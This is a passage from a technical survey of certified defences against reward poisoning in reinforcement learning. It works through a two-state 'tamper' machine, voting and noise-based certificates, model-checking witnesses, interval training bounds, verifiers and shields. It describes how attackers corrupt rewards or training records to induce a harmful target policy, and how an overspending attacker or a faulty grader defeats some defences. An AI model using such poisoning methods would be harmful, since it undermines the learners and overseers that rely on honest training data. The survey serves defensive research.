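If any of the inner products on the right is negative, a large enough λₙ makes the true return as low as we like, so the policy has no guarantee. If none is negative, the worst case is that all the weights are zero, so the true return is at least the observed one. The best defence therefore maximises ⟨R̂, d⟩ over occupancy measures subject to ⟨dₙ − d†, d⟩ ≥ 0 for every tight neighbour. This is a linear program that the learner can solve from corrupted data alone, and its value is a lower bound on the true return. Banihashem and colleagues solved it for a chain of 100 states in under two seconds on a laptop.

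In the two-state machine, the smallest Euclidean attack with a margin of 0.1 produces observed rewards of 0.396 for "work", 0.060 for "tamper", 0 for "return" and 0.544 for "stay". Working then appears to earn 0.396 and π† 0.496. Only "always work" trails π† by exactly 0.1, so the learner's one constraint is that the share of time on "work" must be at least 0.1 times the share on "tamper" plus 0.9 times the share on "stay". The best policy under this constraint works 45% of the time, and its observed and true returns are both 0.45.

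That policy is unsafe. In s0 it tampers with a probability of about 11% on each step, and once in s1 it stays there forever, so the machine eventually ends up where the attacker wanted it. The defence has only delayed the harm, and discounting makes the delay worth 0.45.

A simpler defence avoids every target action. An attacker who minimises Euclidean size never raises the reward of a non-target action, because undoing that change would make the attack cheaper and no less effective. Non-target rewards are therefore at least as high as they look, and so is the return of any policy that uses only those actions. The following table compares the options on the same corrupted rewards. The second row uses the coupled set of Gadot and colleagues, with the attack's true Euclidean size of 0.815 as the budget:

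| Policy | Guaranteed return | True return | Time on "tamper" or "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the observed rewards (π†) | none | 0 | 100% |
| Robust, Euclidean budget of 0.815 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Best defence against a smallest attack | 0.45 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Avoid every target action | 0.40 | 1 | 0% |

The assumption about the attacker raises the best guarantee from −0.09 to 0.45. But the policy with the best guarantee does not have the best outcome, and here the difference is large. Avoiding the target actions does not always work either. If nobody has attacked the machine, the actions that look best are "work" and "return", and avoiding them means tampering and staying, which is the policy π†.

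### The four-state chain and the noise tests

Banihashem and colleagues' main illustration is a chain of four states with the actions "left" and "right", where each move succeeds 90% of the time. The true rewards are −2.5 at the left end, 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 at the right end. The best policy moves back and forth between the middle states. The attacker wants the learner always to go right. The scaled returns, with a discount factor of 0.99, are:

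| Reward table | Optimal policy | Target policy | Defence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The defence policy differs from the target in one state, the second from the right, where it goes left 94% of the time. It recovers a little over half of the return lost to the attack. Its true return equals its observed return, so the bound is exact here.

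The guarantee relies on finding the neighbours that trail by exactly ε, and noise can hide them. Banihashem and colleagues tested this in two larger environments, a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18. They added random noise either to the true rewards before the attack or to the corrupted rewards after it. The defence policy did better than π† throughout. Noise added after the attack did more damage because it breaks the exact ties between neighbours, so the learner misses some of the constraints. Counting near-ties as ties helped with noisy rewards, but could lower the return on clean ones by adding false constraints. The theorem doesn't cover either kind of noise, so these results are evidence about typical noise only.

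The defence policy is also not guaranteed to do better than π†. In an earlier version of the paper, Banihashem and colleagues compare how much true return each policy loses relative to the optimum. If actions have little effect on which state comes next, the defence policy loses at most about half as much as π†, plus a term that the learner can compute. In other environments, the defence policy can align worse than π† with one of the directions dₙ − d†. Then, for any amount, some true reward consistent with the corrupted table makes the defence policy worse than π† by that amount.

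### An attacker who overspends

Everything above assumes that the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, but an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to change them more. The learner usually doesn't know the margin ε, so it assumes an upper limit on it. If the smallest observed gap between π† and a neighbouring policy is below the limit, the learner treats that gap as the attacker's margin. If every gap is above the limit, it concludes that the rewards are uncorrupted and adopts π†.

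An attacker can therefore defeat the defence completely by choosing a margin above the largest one the learner assumes. In the two-state machine, the smallest Euclidean attack with margin ε has size (1 + ε)/1.35. If the learner assumes a margin of at most 0.2, an attacker who raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 needs only 18% more corruption, and the machine tampers and stays, just as it would without the defence.

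Setting the limit very high closes this gap but lowers the return when the rewards are clean. Banihashem and colleagues show the trade-off in a one-state problem with seven actions. The best action has a true reward of 10 and the target action 3. After an attack with a margin of 1, the target action appears to give 8 and two other actions 7. The defence picks evenly among these three, which gives a true average of 7⅓ instead of 3. With a limit of 2 on the margin, the same learner also treats the original rewards as corrupted. It splits its choices evenly between the best action and the second-best, which gives 9, so it averages 9.5 instead of 10.

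Overspending can also make the guarantee false without changing the policy. Suppose the attacker in the two-state machine adds 1 to all four corrupted rewards. Every comparison between policies stays the same, so the learner finds the same tight neighbour and the same defence policy. The program now certifies a return of 1.45, but the true return is still 0.45. A smallest attack never includes such a shift, so the true table lies outside the set that the learner considers.

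The learner must also know how the attacker measures the size of its changes. If it knows only that the attacker minimises some norm other than the largest single change, the policy that avoids target actions keeps its guarantee, but finding the best guarantee becomes NP-hard. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, no policy has any guarantee for some corrupted tables. Changes smaller than the largest one don't affect that norm, so the learner may be able to infer little about the original rewards where those changes occurred. Robust planning also made no difference when the budget limited the largest single change, which is the natural budget for a sensor with a known maximum error.

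### When a return guarantee rules out the harm

A guaranteed return of G excludes π† if π† truly earns less than G. More generally, let ρ* be the highest true return that any policy can earn, and suppose that each unit of time spent on harmful actions lowers the highest achievable return by at least κ. A policy that spends a share H of its time on harm then earns at most ρ* − κH, so a guarantee of G implies

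H ≤ (ρ* − G) / κ.

In the two-state machine, ρ* and κ are both 1. The guarantee of 0.45 allows harm up to 55% of the time, and the defence policy reaches that limit.

The bound is weak when κ is small, which happens if the true reward barely penalises the harm. If tampering and staying earned 0.99 in true reward, κ would be 0.01, and even a guarantee of 0.98 would allow the machine to follow π† forever. The designer would also need to know ρ* and κ, or at least bounds on them, without relying on the rewards that may be corrupt.

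If the designer can list the harmful actions, knows the transition probabilities and controls the planner, they can limit the share of time spent on those actions more directly, by adding one linear constraint on d. This limit holds whatever the rewards are. In the two-state machine, allowing at most 1% of the time on "tamper" and "stay" lowers the guarantee against a smallest attack from 0.45 to 0.40 and raises the true return from 0.45 to 0.99.

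## Offline training data: certificates from voting and from added noise

The certificates so far depend on how the learner turns rewards into a policy, for example by solving an MDP exactly or by updating a Q-table. In offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains a policy on stored records without acting in the world, two other methods work for a wide range of learners. One trains many policies on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, and the other adds random noise during training. Both assume a limit on how many records the corruption alters, but an altered record may contain anything, including false rewards of any size.

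### Splitting the data and voting

Suppose we split a dataset of trajectories into disjoint shards, train a separate policy on each shard, and in every state take the action that most policies choose. Each trajectory lies in one shard, so false rewards in it can affect only one policy. Even if that policy changes completely, at most one vote changes in each state.

Suppose 50 policies vote in state s0 of the two-state machine, 38 for "work" and 12 for "tamper", so "work" leads by 26. Each alteration can move one vote from "work" to "tamper", which cuts the lead by two. After 12 alterations "work" still leads 26 to 24, and after 13 the vote is tied. In general, a lead of at least 2k + 1 survives k alterations, and a lead of exactly 2k survives only if ties go to the leader. The target policy π† tampers in s0, so 12 alterations cannot produce it, whatever happens in s1.

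The number of shards limits how many alterations a vote can withstand. With 50 shards, even a unanimous vote withstands at most 24, or 25 if ties go to the original winner. Adding shards raises the limit but leaves less data to train each policy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports the same limit for classifiers of networked data.

The rule that assigns a trajectory to a shard must depend on that trajectory alone. If it used the order of the file, inserting one trajectory at the top could move all the others to different shards. Wu and colleagues brought voting certificates to offline reinforcement learning with their COPA method. It adds up the pixel values of all the frames in a trajectory, divides by the number of shards, and uses the remainder to choose the shard. An attacker who replaces a whole trajectory can affect two shards, the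 one the old trajectory leaves and the one the new trajectory enters, so COPA counts a replacement as two alterations. False rewards don't change the pixels, so the trajectory stays in its shard. A certificate for 12 alterations therefore covers 12 trajectories with false rewards, but only six replaced ones.

### An unchanged action and an excluded harmful action

COPA's certificate for a single state guarantees that the chosen action does not change. In Ghitu and Wicker's terms, this is stability, which can be far stricter than validity, the property needed to rule out harm. Suppose s0 has a third action, "pause", and the votes are 24 for "work", 22 for "pause" and 4 for "tamper". Ties go to "work" first and to "tamper" last. Two alterations can switch the machine from "work" to "pause", so the certificate for an unchanged action covers only one alteration.

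Making the machine tamper is much harder, because "tamper" has to overtake both of the other actions. With 13 alterations, "tamper" can reach at most 17 votes. "Work" would then have to lose 8 votes and "pause" 6, which takes 14 alterations. With 14 alterations, "tamper" can reach 18 votes, and the other two have to lose only 12 between them. The minimum number of alterations that can make the machine tamper is therefore 14.

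Wu and colleagues prove the general rule. An attacker with k alterations can force action a only if

Σ_a′ max(n(a′) − n(a) − k + t(a′), 0) ≤ k.

Here n counts votes, and t(a′) is 1 if a′ wins ties against a and 0 otherwise. Each term is the number of votes a competing action must lose. The rule is tight if nothing is known about the learner. Comparing only "work" and "tamper", which are 20 votes apart, would have certified just 10 alterations. "This action does not change" and "the other action is not chosen" are the same claim only when each state has two actions.

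A certificate that an action will not change can also apply to a harmful action. If all 50 policies trained on clean data vote to tamper, the certificate for tampering is as strong as it can be. The same problem arises when a user suspects that the data are already corrupt. If at most k alterations separate those data from the clean data, a lead of 2k + 1 proves that the clean data would have led to the same action, but not that the action is safe.

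### Searching for the lowest total reward

Protecting individual actions is not enough to bound the total reward. An attack that changes one action may lead the learner into states it would not otherwise visit, where the votes determine its next action. For example, if altered records make the machine tamper in s0, its next action depends on the votes in s1, a state it would never reach in an uncorrupted run.

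COPA therefore searches a tree of possible runs. For a budget of k, it lists every action that k alterations could force in the first state, follows each one to the next state, and repeats. The lowest total reward on any branch is the certified minimum. COPA then raises k to the next value that makes a new action possible somewhere in the tree, and adds the new branches.

The search requires a fixed start state and actions with deterministic outcomes, and its tree can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and at 75 in Breakout, where a paddle returns a ball. In Highway, a driving simulator, they covered full runs of 30 steps. The minimum can also be lower than any real attack could achieve, because the search lets the attacker choose a new set of k shards in each state, while a real attacker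 has to use the same k altered shards throughout.

### Adding up votes over time

An attacker's best targets are states where the policies disagree, such as the moment when the ball nears the paddle. Wu and colleagues make the vote in these states harder to change by adding up the votes from the last few states. In their example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so changing one vote can change the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for the chosen action and 6 for the other. Corrupting one policy moves at most seven votes, so if an attacker corrupts two, the chosen action still wins by at least 22 to 20.

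Wu and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the number of past states with the largest average lead. An attacker can influence that choice, and in the same example the rule withstands only one alteration. When the number of past states is fixed, an efficient algorithm computes exactly how many alterations leave the action unchanged, but finding exactly which actions an attacker can force, including harmful ones, is NP-complete.

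The table gives results with 50 shards. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average. The reward columns are for DQN without corruption.

| Game | Average alterations survived per state: DQN, QR-DQN, C51 | Reward, one policy trained on all data | Reward, vote in current state | Reward, vote over last four states |
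|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8, 16.8, 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 2.1, 2.1, 2.4 | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway | 7.2, 6.5, 8.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

In Freeway the right action is nearly always to move forward, so the policies agree, and adding up votes over time helps slightly. In the other two games a good player changes direction often, so votes from earlier states make the current choice worse. The single policy's reward in Breakout varied so much between runs that the size of the loss there is uncertain.

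The certified budgets are tiny compared with the data. Freeway had 121,892 training trajectories, and the largest number of alterations certified for any state was about 0.02% of that.

### How noise limits the influence of a record

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training, and its original purpose is to protect the people whose data a model learns from. Suppose two data sets D and D′ differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

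Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, an observer can learn little from the model about whether a particular record was in the data. For the same reason, one false record cannot have much effect on the model.

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a certificate for policies. At each training step, the algorithm computes a model update from a small random batch of records, shrinks the update if it exceeds a limit C, and adds random noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise level. A false record affects a step only if it is in that step's batch, and the noise partly hides its effect. This version covers altered transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. To cover altered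 trajectories, the algorithm trains a copy of the model on each sampled trajectory, limits the total change to each copy, then averages the changes and adds noise.

For r altered records the same inequality holds with larger values of ε and δ. It leads to a bound on return in two steps. If the return lies between 0 and b, its expected value is the integral from 0 to b of the probability that it exceeds t. Applying the inequality to each of these probabilities gives

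return after corruption ≥ e^(−ε) · (return on clean data − bδ).

For example, suppose the two-state machine has an average return of 0.95 after clean training, and each altered record adds 0.05 to ε and nothing to δ. Ten altered records give ε = 0.5 and a guaranteed return of 0.58, while twenty give ε = 1 and a guaranteed return of 0.35.

The certificate depends heavily on the method used to add up privacy loss over thousands of training steps. Liu and colleagues also use Rényi differential privacy, which measures the difference between the two distributions of models in a way that gives a tighter bound on the total loss. In Freeway with DQN at noise level 2, this raised the average number of altered trajectories that the certificate tolerated per state from 0.7 to 58.7.

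To certify actions, they train 50 policies and use the policies' votes to estimate how likely a newly trained policy is to choose each action. The certificate holds if r alterations cannot change which action is most likely.

The privacy inequality also covers classes of harmful policies, which were hard to handle with the exact linear-programming test. Let S contain every policy that stays in s1 for more than a tenth of the time. If clean training produces a policy in S with probability p, corrupted training does so with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. However, it is hard to prove that p is small. Even if none of 50 policies trained on clean data is harmful, p could be as high as 13% at the 99.9% confidence level that Liu and colleagues use.

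### Results with noisy training

Liu and colleagues compared their method with COPA's basic vote on the same data, again with 50 shards. These are the results for DQN, with the Rényi version of the certificate:

| Game | Defence | Average return without corruption | Altered trajectories survived, average per state | Altered transitions survived, average per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
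| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Freeway | Vote | 16.4 | 10.1 | – |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Breakout | Vote | 325.7 | 6.6 | – |

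The third task was Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. Its actions are continuous, so policies rarely choose exactly the same action, and COPA cannot count votes. The average return fell from 96.47 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels 1, 2 and 3.

For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerated about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. But a trajectory contains about 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory budget covers roughly 100 times as much altered data. The transition budget covers less data because an attacker who alters individual transitions can pick the most damaging ones.

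Two attacks on Half-Cheetah changed only the rewards, at noise level 2:

| Share of trajectories altered | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

If the guarantee is sound, the worst return an attacker could cause by altering 20% of the trajectories lies between 23.2 and 61.0. The gap may be this wide partly because the attacks are simple.

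The guarantees may be overstated for two reasons. First, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) finds an error in an analysis by Liu and colleagues, apparently their earlier one for classifiers. The analysis omits the possibility that several altered records land in the same batch and shift the model further than one record could. The 2025 paper cites the earlier work for its own guarantee about r records, so its certified budgets may be too large. Second, the estimate of the clean return uses 500 test runs, ten from each of 50 policies. The formula for the confidence level assumes that all runs are independent, but runs of the same policy are not, so the true confidence is probably below 99.9%.

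### Voting and noise compared

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half of the return in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories altered, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this difference comes from the size of the data sets. The percentages correspond to 70 of 976 trajectories for their method and about 10 of 121,892 for COPA, so the number of altered trajectories is about seven times larger, while the percentage is about 900 times larger. The COPA figure is also for much shorter runs.

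On the same data, at noise levels that give about the same return as voting, adding noise tolerates nearly six times as many altered trajectories as voting does in Freeway, but only 15% more in Breakout. Both methods lose 15% to 19% of the undefended return at those settings.

A vote certificate has no statistical error, because the votes can be counted exactly. It bounds the total reward only for short runs in deterministic environments with a finite set of actions. A certificate from added noise bounds the expected return over runs of any length, in random environments and with continuous actions, but it holds only with a stated confidence.

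Both methods take a lot of computation, since each involved training 50 policies. Wu and colleagues trained every Atari policy for as many steps as a policy that sees all the data, so training took about 50 times as much computation as training a single policy. Running the policies is also slow. A run of Freeway took 79 seconds with 50 policies and the rule that picks how many past states to count, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

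*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that voting is a special case of differential privacy. The mechanism picks one of N shards at random and uses its policy. If r alterations affect at most r shards, the chance of picking an affected one is at most r/N, so the differential privacy inequality holds with ε = 0 and δ = r/N. An action keeps its lead if its share of the votes exceeds every other share by more than 2r/N, which is the 2k + 1 rule.

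### Later certificates

Voting certificates assume that one altered record can completely change a policy, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many training labels an attacker must flip before each shard's classifier switches to a given class, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ten shards certified a median of up to 26.5% more flipped labels with this method than 1,000 shards did under the usual assumption. If this carried over to policies, designers could use fewer shards and give each one more data. So far the method covers only flipped labels in classification, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

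None of these certificates covers a system that keeps learning from rewards after deployment. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train such a system against simulated attackers who corrupt a fraction of its rewards. In their bandit tests, the system did better under attack than existing robust algorithms, but they do not prove a bound.

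### Budgets in records and budgets in reward size

Limiting the number of corruptions works for a few large errors but not for small errors throughout the data. An error of only 0.01 in every record exceeds any useful voting budget, even though the exact test for the two-state machine tolerates an error of 0.49 in every reward.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify classifiers against attackers limited in both how many training examples they alter and how far they move each one. They train on random subsets of the data with added noise, so a certificate can cover more altered examples if each one changes less. A version for rewards would suit a data set with a few large errors, but not one with a small error in every record, since every record would still count as altered.

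For a simple learner with bounded rewards, a limit on the total change in reward can be converted into a limit on the number of false records. Suppose the data contain 100 transitions for each of the machine's four state-action pairs, and the learner averages their rewards after rejecting any outside 0 to 1. One false reward then moves an average by at most 0.01, so 99 of them change the averages by at most 0.99 in total. This is below the radius of 1 in the earlier table, so false rewards in any 99 records cannot produce π†. Voting with 50 shards could certify at most 25 records. Voting gives a weaker result here because it uses no information about the learner, but that also lets it work for neural networks, where nobody can do this calculation.

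Neither voting nor noise protects against a grader that makes the same error throughout the data. In many systems a program, a person or a trained reward model scores every record. If the grader wrongly gives a high score for staying in s1, every record of that action is false, and every shard contains the same error. All 50 policies may then learn to tamper and stay. If they do, the vote is unanimous, and the certificate for an unchanged action reaches its maximum of 24 or 25 alterations. The certificate is correct, because changing 24 records would not change the action. Noisy training has the same weakness, since it limits the influence of a few records but still lets the policy learn any pattern that most records share.

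If many graders scored the data independently, a designer could put each grader's records in a separate shard. A faulty grader would then affect only one vote, however many records it scored, and the budget would be a number of graders instead of a number of records. This works only if most graders do not share a fault, which is hard to ensure for reward models trained on the same human judgements.

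## Formal verification of models, training runs and deployed policies

Formal verification uses software to prove that a system has a stated property in every permitted case. It can help against a faulty grader in two ways. Bounds on a training run can allow for a small error in every record at once. A proof about the actions a deployed policy can take doesn't have to involve the reward, so it holds however badly the grader failed. Verification tools can also check the exact certificate for π†.

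### Witnesses that a small program can check

Probabilistic model checking takes an MDP and a property, such as "the machine eventually enters s1", and computes the highest or lowest probability of that property over all policies. It can do the same for expected rewards. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the model checker Storm to build a model in Python, check properties and extract policies.

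A model checker is a large program and can give wrong answers. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes as bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in outside libraries such as linear-programming solvers. It proposes that the model checker output a certificate with its answer, so that a much simpler program can confirm the answer.

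*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) derives certificates from Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a non-negative combination that is a contradiction. One non-negative number per state-action pair is enough to prove that some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability, and one number per state is enough to prove that no policy reaches it with more than a given probability.

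Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 fit this form. Suppose the two-state machine's run ends with probability 0.1 after each step and reaches the goal if the last action was "work". The probability of reaching the goal then equals the scaled return. For the policy that always works, the certificate is the expected number of times the policy takes each action, which is 10 for "work" and 0 for the others. Dividing by 10 gives the occupancy measure (1, 0, 0, 0).

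The comparison policy from the exact test is therefore a witness of this kind. To confirm that a budget of 0.49 per reward is safe, a checker needs only two occupancy measures, (1, 0, 0, 0) for always working and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9) for π†, and five lines of arithmetic:

| What to check | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Always working: time in s0 equals time arriving there | 1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 |
| Always working: time in s1 equals time arriving there | 0 = 0.9 × 0 |
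| π†: time in s0 equals time arriving there | 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 |
| π†: time in s1 equals time arriving there | 0.9 = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) |
| The advantage exceeds what the attacker can remove | 1 > 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 |

A certificate with one number per state can also confirm the opposite claim, that a budget of 0.5 is unsafe. Under the attack, the observed reward is 0.5 for "work", "tamper" and "stay", and 0 for "return". The certificate assigns a value of 5 to both states. Working, tampering and staying each give 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and returning gives 4.5. No action gives more than the assigned value, so no policy can earn more than 5. The target policy earns exactly 5, so it ties for best.

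Chatterjee and colleagues' fixed-point certificates generalise this second check. The checker updates every claimed value once, using the best available action. If no value rises, the claimed values are valid upper bounds.

Lower bounds are harder to certify without discounting, because a false bound can pass the update check in a loop. Suppose that "stay" is the only action in s1 and leads back to s1, so a run from s1 never reaches the goal. A claim that the run reaches the goal with probability 1 still passes, because the update leaves the claimed probability unchanged. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require a step count for each state, which must be at least one more than the count of some possible next state. A state that leads only to itself cannot have a finite count, so the checker rejects the claim.

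They proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate an executable checker that calculates with exact fractions. A standard algorithm with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, and checking also exposed bugs in the new code. Two better algorithms together certified 396 of 447 test cases. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states.

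These limits are tighter than they sound because the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable. A machine with 24 on-off switches has almost 17 million states. The verification also covers only the steps after the MDP has been written out as a table. Nobody has verified the translation from the modelling language into that table, and no checker can establish whether the table describes the real machine.

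*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) provides certificates for more complex properties that combine several requirements on infinite runs, such as returning to s0 infinitely often while keeping the risk of a fault low.

### Carrying bounds through a training run

The exact test assumes that the learner finds the optimum for the rewards it receives. For a neural network, a proof can instead follow the training algorithm. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes an interval for each network parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker altered up to n records in each training batch. The method updates these intervals after every training step.

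In one example, a model has a single parameter, θ, which is its estimate of the reward for "work". θ starts at 0, and every training step uses the same ten records, all with a true reward of 1. An attacker may change the reward in one record to any value from 0 to 1. Training minimises the squared error (θ − y)², where y is the recorded reward, so the gradient for each record is 2(θ − y). The learning rate is 0.1.

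At the first step, each clean record has a gradient of −2, and the altered record's gradient lies between −2 and 0, so the average gradient is between −2 and −1.8. θ starts at 0, and subtracting a tenth of the average gradient puts it between 0.18 and 0.2.

At the second step, the gradients of the clean records lie between −1.64 and −1.6, and the altered record's gradient lies between −1.64 and 0.4. The average gradient lies between −1.64 and −1.4. To cover every case, interval arithmetic combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient, which gives 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32, and the highest θ with the lowest gradient, which gives 0.2 + 0.164 = 0.364.

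No actual training run reaches either end of this interval. The gradient of −1.4 occurs only if θ was 0.2, not 0.18. The values that training can really reach lie between 0.324 and 0.36. Gradient descent corrects a high estimate downwards more than a low one, which brings different runs closer together. Interval arithmetic loses track of which θ produced which gradient, so it adds this correction to the spread instead of subtracting it. At each step, the width of the interval grows by a factor of 1.2, plus 0.02 for the altered record, while the true spread shrinks by a factor of 0.8 before the same 0.02 is added:

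| Training steps | Width of the interval | True spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 1.18 | 0.10 |

After 14 steps the interval is wider than the range of possible rewards, so it gives no useful bound, even though the attacker cannot move the estimate by more than 0.1.

The method also loses precision on networks with many parameters because it picks the n most damaging records separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set of n records for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The proof applies only to a fixed starting point, data order and set of training settings. If false rewards can have any size, training must clip each entry of each record's gradient to a limit κ, so that n false records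 add at most nκ to any entry of the summed gradient.

After training, interval arithmetic can bound each action's score over all parameter values in the intervals. If some action's lowest possible score in a state is above the highest possible score for "tamper", no corruption within the budget can make the network tamper in that state. Corruption could still change which of the other actions the network picks, so this proves validity but not stability.

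The experiments used small networks, or small parts of larger ones. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons trained on batches of 10,000 records to predict household electricity use. Unlike voting, the method still gave informative bounds on the network's error when the attacker could alter every record by a limited amount. To classify eye scans, the researchers retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, on batches of 6,000 scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the classifier's accuracy before retraining until about 600 scans in each batch had wrong labels.

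Voting did better than gradient bounds at resisting a few large errors, the task it was designed for. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ensemble of 3,000 voting models gave stronger guarantees in every comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels. But the ensemble took about 20 hours, while the gradient bounds took a few seconds.

The same paper tests how much of the widening is avoidable. The researchers trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 points in 14 batches, and one label could be wrong:

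| Method | Total width of the final intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program over the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact program for one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact program over the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each batch exactly helps little, because each batch passes only a list of intervals to the next, and information about which parameter values can occur together is still lost. Only a program that describes the whole run keeps that information. Trying every possible flipped label confirmed that such a program gave the narrowest possible final interval for each parameter.

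In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) include the final test of the model in the same program. Solving it to optimality gives both the most damaging attack and a proof that no attack does more damage, much as duality does for a single target policy. So far they have exactly certified only small linear models.

All these results are for supervised learning. They could apply to a policy that imitates recorded actions, or to a reward model fitted to recorded scores. Q-learning would be harder to certify because its training targets include its own uncertain estimates. If θ in the example were a Q-value with a discount factor of 0.9, and interval arithmetic treated each appearance of θ separately, the width of its interval would grow by a factor of 1.38 per step instead of 1.2.

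### Checking the trained network

A designer can also examine the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, such as "the score for 'tamper' is never the highest". It either proves the property for every input in the set or finds an input that violates it.

Most of the best verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on the outputs, as in the training example but with the parameters fixed. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is not. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

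Neural network verifiers do well on standard tests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

But the difficulty also depends on how many inputs the proof has to cover. Many of the problems only test whether a classification survives tiny changes to one image. Even so, the vision transformers in the competition had just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. To prove that a policy never tampers, a verifier has to cover every state the system could be in. One set of problems covers the whole state space for simple control tasks, but its networks have only 1,000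 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state. Those sizes are a better guide to what verifiers can prove about a policy than the figure of 138 million.

The competition also shows why independent checking matters. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Unlike the MDP certificates above, these proofs don't come with a witness that a small program can check. Ladner and colleagues name providing such witnesses as a long-term goal.

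### Blocking harmful actions whatever the reward

A shield instead restricts what the learner can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two designs. In one, the shield comes before the learner and gives it only safe actions to choose from at each step. In the other, the shield comes after the learner and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

The designer computes the shield from a model of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the system has some strategy that avoids harm forever, whatever the environment does. To find these states, the designer starts with every state that isn't harmful, removes each state where every action could lead outside the set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system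 inside the remaining set.

Suppose the designer of the two-state machine declares s1 harmful. The safe set is then s0 alone. Tampering leads out of it and working does not, so the shield blocks "tamper" and the machine always chooses to work, even if an attacker shows a reward of one million for tampering. An unlimited attacker can still choose among the remaining policies, but π† is no longer one of them, so the proof holds for this harm under any amount of reward corruption.

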